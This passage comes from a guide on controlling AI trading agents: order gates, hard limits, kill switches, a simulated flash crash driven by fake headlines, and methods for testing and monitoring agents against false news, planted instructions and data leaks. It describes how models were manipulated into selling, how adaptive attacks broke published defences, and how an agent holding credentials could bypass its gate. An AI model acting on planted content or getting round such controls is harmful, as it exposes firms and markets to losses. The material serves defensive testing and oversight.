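Checks on news and prices will sometimes fail, so a firm also needs controls that work when the agent is already relying on false information. A hard limit is a cap on orders, positions or losses that ordinary software enforces and the model cannot change. A kill switch stops trading immediately, without any input from the model.

### Twenty-four orders in four minutes

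Suppose the example fund lets its trading agent send orders without approval, and false news leads it to sell $2 million of shares every ten seconds. If a trader takes four minutes to react, the agent will have sent 24 orders worth $48 million, almost a quarter of the fund. If the fund then buys the shares back at prices 5% higher, it loses $2.4 million. A daily limit of $10 million on orders would stop the agent after five orders, in less than a minute, and cut the loss to $500,000.

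A cap on order size would not help if $2 million is a normal order for the fund. A limit of one order a minute would hold total sales to $8 million in the first four minutes, but the selling would continue until someone noticed.

The limit has to count orders as the agent sends them. If it counts only completed trades, and the broker takes 30 seconds to confirm each one, two or three more orders get through.

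### Where each control sits

The agent should send its orders to a gate, software that checks each one before it goes to the broker and then the exchange. The table shows one reasonable arrangement.

| Control | What it does | Where it sits | Who may change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | Holds large orders until a person accepts them | Between the agent and the gate | Risk manager, with the head of trading |
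| Order-size limit | Rejects a single order above a set value | Gate, with a backup at the broker | Risk manager; the broker sets its own |
| Rate limit | Caps the number or total value of orders in a period | Gate | Risk manager |
| Price collar | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | Gate and broker | Risk manager; the broker sets its own |
| Position limit | Rejects an order that would make a holding too large | Gate, using the broker's record of holdings | Risk manager |
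| Loss limit | Stops new orders once losses reach a set level | A separate monitor that can close the gate | Risk manager |
| Kill switch | Blocks new orders and cancels unfilled ones | Gate and broker | Any trader can press it; only the risk manager can restart trading |

Only the gate should hold the password for the brokerage account, because an agent that has the password and can run code could bypass the gate and send orders directly to the broker. The gate comes after human approval so that it can block an order above the hard limits even if a trader believes a false memo and approves the order.

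*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, notes that some prototypes use a language model to translate a firm's written policy into limits that software can enforce. The translation may vary from one run to the next, so a person should check the limits and lock them before the agent trades.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people bet on events, with five limits outside the model. They cap each trade, the total at stake and the amount bet on any one event, close a position that has lost too much, and stop new positions after a large fall in the account. The last limit uses this formula:

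drawdown = (highest value so far − current value) / highest value so far

If the example fund falls from $200 million to $190 million, its drawdown is 5%. The cap per event also matters for shares, because an agent could stay within its limit for each bank and still bet far too much on banks as a group.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), an audit of agents that trade options, describes one design in which ordinary software chooses and checks each trade and the model can only veto it. A deceived model could block a good trade but could not place a bad one.

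*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent with a similar gate, which never lets a value cap block an order to close an options position. Zhang argues that a gate that traps its owner in a position is itself a hazard. A fund should be careful about giving its agent the same exemption, because a false report of an arrest works by making the agent sell what it holds. The exemption could cover only orders that a person enters. The gate should also check the broker's records to confirm that an order closes a position, since the TradeTrap agent kept selling shares it wrongly treated as its own.

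### What human approval catches

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong field and created an enormous order to sell shares. According to the FCA (2024), Britain's markets regulator, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Two hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and the FCA found that no hard block would have rejected the order as a whole.

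No AI was involved, but a trader who approves an agent's orders all day could easily develop the same habit. The approval screen should show a few facts that could change the decision, such as the size of the order, the current price and the source of the claim behind the trade. The approval threshold should apply to the agent's total trading in each share each day. If it applied only to single orders above $1 million, the agent could send 20 orders of $900,000 and trade $18 million without anyone's approval.

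Zhang's system gives some evidence that a person can catch poor judgement that software checks miss. It trades at real market prices in an account with no real money. In the first two and a half weeks, the operator accepted four of the agent's proposed changes to its own trading rules and rejected two that had passed every software check. For the next five weeks, changes took effect without approval. The software checks passed all 56 changes, but the operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after eight days. That is far too slow if a bad rule is losing money. The trial had only one operator, so another might have rejected more or fewer changes.

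The agent could propose new trading rules but could not expand its own trading authority or switch off a strategy's monitoring. A fund should protect its limits the same way, for example by letting one person tighten a limit but requiring two to loosen it.

A control can also be off without anyone noticing. Zhang found that four strategies had been marked as drafts for days, so their stop-losses were not running, even though every screen showed them as normal. After each change to the system, a firm should send the gate a test order that it ought to reject.

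A kill switch has to work even if the agent's software has frozen, so it should cancel unfilled orders at the broker and withdraw the gate's permission to send new ones. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures. Some halts need to be automatic, because a switch that a person must trigger would not have helped during the first four minutes of the earlier example.

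### How three models reacted to a fake headline and old hoaxes

Wang and Saxena tested what automatic halts and limits do when many agents trade the same share. They first measured how three current models trade by giving GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 market situations, each presented three times. In every situation the model held 300 shares. The researchers varied the stock, the price change over the last five minutes, and whether the position was new or had already lost 3%. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the American securities regulator was investigating the company's accounts.

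They also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the share of decisions to sell.

| Text | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press post about the White House, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
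| False post about the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold, they almost always sold the whole position. The invented report worked without a source, unlike the similar report in the earlier tests of GPT-4o-mini.

Luna usually replied that the report of explosions needed confirmation, which looks like good judgement, but it sold every time after the Emulex release. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when the White House post named "Barack Obama", as the original did, but 96% of the time when the researchers wrote "the President" instead. When it didn't sell in response to the version with the name, it mostly identified the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. Its caution apparently came from training data about the old hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

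Without a headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall.

### A simulated market with 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then built a market in one share, worth a constant $100, and ran it for an hour in steps of one second. The price moved as follows:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

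The price impact λ started at $0.0004 a share and rose up to fivefold in volatile periods, as trading became harder. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each agent managed 300 shares, decided once every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had in the same situation.

Speed matters a great deal in this market. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price settles where the other traders buy 200 a second:

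200 / 80 = $2.50 below value

The simulated fall was 2.6%. The 400 agents together also held 120,000 shares, but after the fake headline they sold them within about four minutes, or roughly 500 a second. The same calculation gives a fall of $6.25, but the actual fall averaged 9.6%, probably because the orders arrived unevenly and λ rose. The agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

The researchers define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

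The team also tested two shocks without fake news, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes and a larger sale that caused a crash by itself. It switched on three controls separately and together:

- The **automatic halt** froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall.
- The **hard limits** capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position.
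- The **second-source rule** let agents act on a headline only if another source confirmed it.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Ordinary large sale | Crash from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
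| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking sources doesn't stop agents from selling because the price is falling. When the source check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs, but adding the halt and hard order limits prevented every crash.

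When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%, but with the halt and limits it stayed at 9.2%.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

American exchanges pause trading in a share after some sharp price moves, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulation, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

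The average followed the price down. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is:

(60 × $100 + 240 × $96) / 300 = $96.80

The lower boundary is 5% below that, at $91.96, so a price of $92 does not reach it. With the exchange's rule on, 400 DeepSeek agents still pushed the price down by 8.2%.

The rule paused trading about twice per run in the outside crash, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. A firm therefore can't rely on the exchange to stop its agent, especially since the exchange doesn't know how much the firm can afford to lose.

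### What the simulation assumes

The result depends mainly on agents reading the same feed and selling their whole positions at about the same time. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Similarly, when the agents had five different investing styles, the market crashed in 4% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400.

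The simulated share was also thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but those accounts would all have to hold the same share and react the same way.

These were small retail accounts, but in this model the price depends only on how many shares traders sell and how fast. One fund whose agent sold $12 million of a thinly traded share in four minutes could do about as much damage as the 400 agents, and the fund itself would suffer most of it.

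### Whether real agents act alike

The evidence that models make the same mistakes is stronger than the evidence that real agents already trade together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value explained. What remained was correlated across models, and more so for more capable ones. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. The variance of an average of N such models is:

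variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's unexplained response and ρ is the average correlation. The last term does not shrink as N grows. The study measured σ² at 0.021 and the last term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance. Buying a second model from another supplier therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

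Acting alike is not always harmful. In the same study's simulated market, agents that knew a share's approximate value moved the price closer to it, and larger groups did this better. In the study's other test, shared commentary drove prices away from value, but it also told the agents to use a lower valuation, so the test combined false evidence with something close to an instruction.

Another way to express the problem is as a number of independent opinions:

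effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses this formula. According to Wang and Saxena, the paper found that ten models trained on human preferences were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The main model was small and answered general-knowledge questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how ten funds would trade.

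The Straits Times reports that Meng and Chen examined nearly one million institutional holdings and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI use spread, especially at firms that used it more. This does not establish that AI caused the change. According to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a Bank of England committee concluded in April 2026 that financial firms' use of agents did not yet threaten the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

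### AI speculators who exploit trend followers

Agents can also coordinate without reading the same news. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes experiments with programs that were not language models and learned to trade by trial and error. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, several programs that could plan ahead learned to respond to good news by buying together until the price rose above the share's value. Trend followers, who buy because a price is rising, pushed it further. The programs then sold to the trend followers and profited as the price fell back.

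Such a scheme is hard to sustain, as Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Each speculator is tempted to sell early once the price is far above value, and if the price never gets that far, the others can do little to punish a defector. The programs overcame this by learning to react when the price crossed certain levels, but they settled on the destabilising strategy only when trend following was strong.

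Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets because programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know that they are in an experiment. But the simulated market was still much simpler than a real one, and its trend followers could not learn to stop. The practical danger for a firm is that its own agent becomes the trend follower. Wang and Saxena's first agent had instructions to trade with the trend, and DeepSeek sold into falling prices without being told to. A position limit caps how much the agent can buy from the speculators, although it does not detect the scheme.

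### The case against tight limits

Tight limits can stop a fund from making a sound trade when it most needs to. Suppose real bad news makes the example fund want to sell $30 million of shares. The $10 million limit blocks $20 million of that, and if prices fall another 5% before someone raises the limit, the fund loses $1 million. In the earlier example, the same limit saved $1.9 million. On average, then, the limit saves more than it loses only if a runaway agent is more than about half as likely as a real crisis of this kind. If the risk manager can raise the limit before prices fall more than 1%, the loss drops to $200,000, and the limit is worth having even if a runaway agent is only about a tenth as likely. A firm should put as much work into raising a limit quickly and safely as into choosing its level.

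Automatic halts also stop agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm simulated hour, the halt started 0.6 times on average with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 and still gave good protection. Real markets would probably trigger more false halts, because real prices fall by three standard deviations in a minute more often than the simulation's random noise does. For a share that typically moves 2% in a 390-minute trading day, such a fall is only about 0.3%. An attacker who knew the threshold could also freeze a fund's agent by pushing down the price of a thinly traded share.

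A limit that sells shares is much more dangerous than one that only stops trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced their loss limit with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to push other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales lowered it further. A stop-loss at one small fund would not cause this, but stop-losses at many funds with the same threshold might.

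Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, notes that investors managing $60 billion to $90 billion by formula sold into the crash of October 1987, and that funds with similar positions sold together in August 2007. Kohli simulated AI advisers that manage many clients' savings and found that shared models led clients to crowd into the same shares. Market-wide selling came mainly from identical risk rules, and using a wider range of model suppliers barely changed it. Varying the rules, spreading trades over several days and limiting the advisers' combined trading reduced by 63% the severe market falls that the advisers caused, at no measurable cost to clients. The simulated advisers followed formulas for how a model might behave, so the result is better evidence about risk rules than about language models.

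Stopping the agent leaves the fund holding the falling shares. When Wang and Saxena tested a real 8% fall in value, investors still did better with the halt and limits than without them, because uncontrolled agents sold well below the new value. But that test covered a single drop, and if a company's value keeps falling for a week, a person has to decide whether to sell while the agent is halted. The firm needs to name that person in advance and make sure they can place orders without the agent.

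## Designing tests and monitoring that give reliable results

Order limits reduce the losses from a failed defence, but a firm also needs to know how often its defences fail. A badly designed test can make a vulnerable agent look safe, or make random variation look like the effect of an attack. A good test compares the agent's decisions with and without an attack and keeps everything else the same.

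### Fixing the system and measuring random variation

The firm should first test an isolated copy of the system that uses recorded news and prices and has no connection to the broker. The firm should keep everything in the copy fixed during the test, including the model version, instructions, tools, saved memory, defences and the code that turns the model's answers into orders.

The firm should also record the settings its software actually sends to the model. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, studied 2,957 runs of agents that handled invented compliance alerts and data errors. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary), but the software had not sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, it filled in a default, and the logs did not distinguish defaults from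 real decisions. If a trading system's default is to hold, an agent that breaks down during an attack could appear to have resisted it.

The next step is to record the agent's decisions on ordinary data, repeating each one several times. Wang and Saxena repeated the decision ten times for each of 15 stocks and saw no changes. Their agent made only one call to the model, with very little randomness. Khatchadourian's agents chose their own tools and were less consistent. Depending on the model and task, they gave the same decision in every repeat in 64% to 100% of cases.

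These percentages also depend on the number of repeats. An agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and one other answer the rest of the time, will agree with itself in every run with the following probability:

3 runs: 0.9³ + 0.1³ ≈ 73%

8 runs: 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ ≈ 43%

The firm should compare each attacked run and each ordinary run with the agent's usual decision. If 10% of ordinary runs and 40% of attacked runs differ from it, the attack raised the rate of changed decisions by about 30 percentage points. Some models, including GPT-5, don't let the user set the temperature. For GPT-5, Wang and Saxena used the most common of three ordinary decisions as the baseline.

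Runs that end in the same decision can also differ in ways that matter. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent found a negative trade price and quarantined the record in all three runs, but it called the tool for alerting a person only in the first. A trading test should compare tool calls and order sizes as well as the choice to buy, sell or hold.

### Presenting the attack as the agent would really see it

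A test can miss a weakness if it labels the false item as an attack. Wang and Saxena showed four models the same 12 texts both with a label marking the text as adversarial and as an ordinary headline at the start of the feed. They used three stocks and three runs each.

| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, blended in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
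| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A firm that ran only the labelled test would have chosen Claude in the belief that it was immune. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also moved the text from the end of the news to the beginning. A firm should try the text in several positions and send the item through its full process of cleaning, searching and ranking. It should do this in a private copy of the feed, since a fake story on a public website could mislead investors.

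The test also needs a comparison run with a harmless text of similar length in place of the manipulated one. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their 150 repeats rule out random variation but not the effect of adding any block of text. If a paragraph about office furniture changes as many decisions as a false arrest report, the agent is probably reacting to added text in general rather than to the false claim.

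### Scoring the defended system

The firm should compare each decision made under attack with the decision the defended system makes without the attack. Suppose a group of debating agents would normally buy a share, while a single agent would hold it. If false news makes the group hold, a comparison with the single agent shows no change, even though the attack prevented a purchase. When Wang and Saxena corrected this error in their results, the debating group's failure rate rose from 74% to 84%.

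The firm also has to test the whole system, because even a strict check can't stop attacks that bypass it. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested AttriGuard, a defence that passes some actions automatically and sends others for closer review. The review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of those passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. Overall, the defence blocked 36% of unauthorised actions and 47% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

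A low attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-positive rate and showing how both rates change as each defence becomes stricter. Their test software lists the undefended agent at 61.7% attack success with no false positives, and the aggregator at 9.5% with almost none. But the ordinary news in that test rarely called for a trade, so a system that ignored every important story could score just as well.

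To measure how often a defence blocks or delays legitimate trades, a firm needs to test it on genuine news that should cause a trade, such as 200 past announcements of takeovers, profit warnings and regulators' decisions. If the defence blocks six of them, or delays them until the trade is no longer worth making, its false-positive rate is 3%. The announcements should date from after the model's training, so that its training data cannot include what happened next.

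The last figure is the money at risk, which can reverse a ranking of defenses based on attack success alone. Suppose the example fund is choosing between a filter and a cap to protect a $4 million position, and that a mistaken sale costs 5% of the amount sold.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Amount sold | Average loss per attack | Loss when an attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
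| Filter | 20% | $4 million | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Cap | 50% | $1 million | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The cap lets through more than twice as many attacks, but the fund loses less money. The fund should make this calculation with the orders from its own test, because the successful attacks may be the ones that cause the largest trades.

### How many trials are enough

If no attack succeeds in 150 independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, a run of 150 failures would happen about 5% of the time:

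(1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a success, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even 2% is a high rate if attempts are easy to repeat, since 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The American standards agency NIST advises testing repeated attempts and reporting results for each task as well as the average.

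Ten repeats on each of 15 stocks are not 150 independent trials. The repeats share the same prices, news and date, so they mostly give the same answer. The earlier formula for independent opinions, adapted to several stocks, gives the effective number:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per stock, and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With 150 runs, ten repeats and a correlation of 0.9, the result is about 16. If none of those 16 succeeded, the true rate could still be about 17%.

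The same reasoning explains the 78% to 100% interval for the two texts that changed Wang and Saxena's agent's decision on all 15 stocks. They counted each stock once. The lower end is the success rate p at which 15 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p¹⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.78

The upper end is 100% because no trial failed. The interval describes how well these texts might work on similar stocks under similar conditions. It does not cover other texts, dates or models. More repeats on the same 15 stocks would not narrow it much, so the testing budget would be better spent on more companies and dates.

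Picking out an attack's strongest result after testing also exaggerates how well the attack works. In Wang and Saxena's event tests, each of the 22 kinds of event changed every decision on at least one of the 15 stocks. Each stock had only three runs, so one such result among 15 stocks is not surprising. A firm that reports the strongest attack on its agent should repeat that attack on new dates before relying on the result.

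### Testing against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks only measures protection against attacks that are already known, while real attackers can see what fails and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

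Later studies support this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could observe the results and revise the text. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives one reason why defences appear to do so well in fixed tests. Its fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work.

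The attack in an adaptive test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training agents to resist planted instructions and tests it with an automated attack. The attack program never got enough feedback to improve its attempts, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of safety. Before testing a defence, a firm should confirm that its attack program can beat an undefended copy of the agent.

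These studies mostly concern planted instructions, and there is much less evidence on false news. In the Bitcoin test by Liu and colleagues, feedback from the agent raised the number of changed decisions from 13 to 16 out of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Wang and Saxena did not refine their texts, so an attacker who refined them would probably do better against their agent.

A practical test gives skilled attackers a fixed number of attempts and shows them what a real attacker could see. An outsider might see only the fund's effect on prices, while an insider could see each decision. The firm should run the test with both kinds of access and report how the attackers' success grows with the number of attempts. It should also keep some attacks hidden from the people who build the defences, so they cannot tune the system to the test.

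### A parallel test for leaks

A leak test needs secrets that would not harm the firm if they got out, so the firm fills a copy of its research system with invented notes about real companies, including planned trades, price targets and a made-up trading rule. The agent then does ordinary research while the firm records everything the agent sends out, sorted by recipient.

As in the earlier test on past projects, an observer model is given only what one recipient would see. The MosaicLeaks tests by Gurung and colleagues are a useful template for scoring its guesses, because their judge compares each guess with the truth without access to the agent's notes or the observer's reasoning.

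To separate leaks from lucky guesses, the firm can run each project twice with opposite secrets. In one version, the notes contain a plan to buy the company's shares, and in the other, a plan to bet against them. The observer gets the traffic from one version, chosen at random, and guesses which plan the notes contained. Random guesses would be right about half the time. If the observer is right in 30 of 40 projects, the chance of doing that well by luck is about one in a thousand.

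A test with a weak observer can understate leaks. On the same 100 tasks, Gurung and colleagues' usual observer found private facts in 38.3% of runs, while the stronger Opus 4.7 found them in 52.0%. For the agent trained to protect privacy, the figures were 7.3% and 14.3%. The training still helped, but the usual observer caught only about half as many of the trained agent's leaks as Opus 4.7 did. Gurung and colleagues also counted every private fact equally, whereas a fund should weight a planned order far more heavily than last year's training budget.

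The firm should then repeat the test with planted instructions and an attacker who adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to make more than 20,000 attempts to extract planted secrets, testing nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for protecting passwords and other fixed strings, but a trading strategy is harder to filter because an agent can describe it in many ways.

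### What to log once the agent is live

Tests cover only the situations someone thought of, so monitoring has to continue after launch. This monitoring has no settled method. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance in three workshops and a review of research on monitoring AI systems in use.

For each decision, the firm should save enough to run it again:

- the exact text and data the model received, with the source and arrival time of each item;
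- the model version, instructions, settings and a dated copy of the memory;
- every tool request, including its details, result and any error;
- the model's answer, the order that the software created from it, and whether the gate accepted it;
- every outgoing request, even one that a defence blocked.

Logs should record each retry separately, because a successful second attempt can hide what went wrong in the first. They should also include the inputs to each tool call, since the name "price lookup" alone doesn't show whether the agent asked about the right company. Legal record-keeping duties may require more than this.

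### Signs of manipulation

Returns don't reliably reveal an attack. In the earlier attack tests, the simulated trading system of Rizvani and colleagues usually remained profitable even after an attack, so its owner would have had little reason to investigate. How the agent reached its decision is a better indicator.

| Sign | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| An unusual order depends on one unverified item | Rerun the decision without the item |
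| Several unusual orders rely on one publisher or saved note | Group orders by the origin of their evidence |
| The agent's prices or holdings look wrong | Compare them with a second vendor and the broker |
| A memo cites a source that no tool returned | Compare the memo with the tool results |
| A request contains a planted marker or goes to a new address | Inspect the gateway's log |

None of these signs proves an attack, because a supplier's mistake can produce wrong prices and a genuine scoop may come from a single source. But the signs give the firm a short list of decisions to examine, which is much easier than investigating every loss.

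### Replaying a decision without the suspect item

Suppose the example fund's agent sells its $4 million position after reading 40 news items, one of them an unconfirmed arrest report. An investigator can rerun the decision 20 times with all 40 items and 20 times without the report. If the agent sells in 19 of the runs with the report and 2 of the runs without it, the report almost certainly caused the sale.

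*CausalArmor* (2026) uses a more formal version of this comparison to detect planted instructions:

influence of an item = log P(action with the item) − log P(action without it)

If the selling rates are 95% and 10%, the influence is log(0.95/0.10), or about 2.25. An item with no effect scores zero. In a successful attack, an outside text typically gains influence over the action while the user's request loses it.

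That pattern is less useful for trading, because outside information should determine most trades. Ahad and colleagues show that it can mislead even for a simple payment. They moved a recipient's account number from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result and left the payment unchanged. This harmless change made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases, and on average it moved the score further than sending the money to the wrong person did. A replay can therefore identify the item that caused a trade, but someone still has to check whether the item is true.

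Replays can also miss the cause. If two false articles each persuade the agent to sell, removing only one won't change the decision, so the investigator should also try removing all items with the same origin at once. If the agent makes a tool request during the replay that it didn't make in the original run, the log will contain no response, so the replay software needs a fixed rule, such as using an archive from the same date or stopping the run. It should never call the live service, because today's data could change the decision and the request could reveal what the firm is investigating.

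When several agents contributed, the investigator also needs to know where the decision went wrong. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns an agent's work from each step to find the last step where rerunning could still change the outcome. In trading, this might be the analyst's memo, even though a later agent sent the order. Shah tested the method on small artificial problems with known answers, so it still needs testing on real trading failures.

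### Retesting after a model update

A model update can change how the agent responds to attacks even if its ordinary trading looks the same. Before switching, the firm should run the old and new versions on the same cases, including both attacks and genuine news. Running a smaller set of cases every day can catch changes that a supplier makes without notice.

A real change is easier to detect when the firm runs both models on the same attack cases and compares the results case by case. Suppose the old model fails 10 of 100 independent cases and the new one fails 20, fixing 4 of the old failures and introducing 14 new ones. If the update had made no overall difference, each of those 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 14 or more new failures would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The firm should keep the old version until it understands the new failures. It also needs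 a plan for when the supplier withdraws the old version, such as trading with smaller limits or without the agent.

### Responding to an incident

When someone suspects manipulation, the first step is to stop the agent from trading and put a named person in charge of its positions. That person should check holdings against the broker's records before placing any correcting orders. Meanwhile, the security team should save the raw feeds, logs and memory before anyone restarts or cleans the system.

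If a trading strategy may have leaked, the team should close the agent's outside connections and replace its credentials. Traders may need to cancel or change planned orders that others could now know about.

The team then has to find every memo, saved note and order that relied on the suspect item, because removing the original leaves the copies in place. An AI reviewer can help search the logs, but it should not see the agents' explanations first. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examined cases in which none of the agents had identified the true source of an error. AI auditors were much worse at finding that source when an otherwise identical report included an agent's conclusion. Trading can restart with lower limits once the repaired system passes the original tests and a new one based on the incident.

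### Protecting the logs

The logs contain the firm's research, positions and planned orders, so a thief might prefer them to the agent. The agent should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete old ones. Investigators should have access only to the cases they are working on, and the firm should record who opens each case. An outside company that monitors the agent also receives the strategy, so it needs the same limits as a model supplier.

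A firm can keep a log private and still prove that nobody has altered it. It calculates a hash of the log, a short code that changes if any part of the log changes, and deposits the hash with an outside party. Nobody can work out what happened in a disputed trade from the hash alone, so the firm also has to keep the full log under its own control for as long as it may need to replay the decision.

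## Meeting the rules and showing evidence to supervisors

The limits, tests and logs that protect a firm from a deceived agent are also the best evidence it can give a supervisor. Regulators wrote most of the relevant rules before language-model agents existed, so the rules rarely mention such agents. The rules that apply depend mainly on the type of firm trading, and a fund's broker often has more detailed duties than the fund.

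### The American market access rule

SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

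SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the market access rule covers orders generated by a computer as well as those entered by a trader. If any electronic system helps carry out a trade, the checks must be automatic, so having a trader approve each of the agent's orders doesn't replace them. The broker should also be able to show why it chose each threshold. The rule does not cover futures.

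The example fund has no duties under this rule. If the broker set the fund's threshold at $50 million a day, all $48 million of the mistaken sales in the earlier example would still go through.

Knight Capital's losses show why firms need to check orders just before they reach the market. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The following year, in the first case under its market access rule, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls just before orders left for the market and fined it $12 million.

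FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, still finds weaknesses in brokers' controls. Its *Market Access Rule* lists brokers that set limits too high for their business, could not justify them, or had no procedure for reversing temporary increases. Some could not say which controls their yearly review had covered. A broker aware of these findings will probably ask the fund how its agent trades. The fund should have an answer ready and ask the broker to set a threshold close to the fund's own limit.

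### Duties of the fund's manager

If the example fund is a private American fund, its manager would generally have to register with the SEC as an investment adviser, because it manages more than $150 million. Registered advisers must adopt written compliance policies, review them every year and keep most records for five years. Their record of each order must identify who recommended the trade and who placed it, but the requirement makes no provision for recommendations from software. The fund should name the trader who approved the order and store the agent's memo and model version with the order record.

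On 23 October 2026 the SEC (2026) listed "super intelligence" among its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) explains that the agency now uses this term for AI, following an executive order, and that the legal standards have not changed. Examiners will check whether a firm describes its AI accurately to investors and whether its operations match that description. They will also review data-loss prevention, access controls and supplier risks.

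Loose claims about human review are risky. If a fund tells clients that a trader reviews every order, but its log shows 60 approvals in ten minutes, an examiner could reasonably call the claim misleading even though it is literally true.

### European trading and resilience rules

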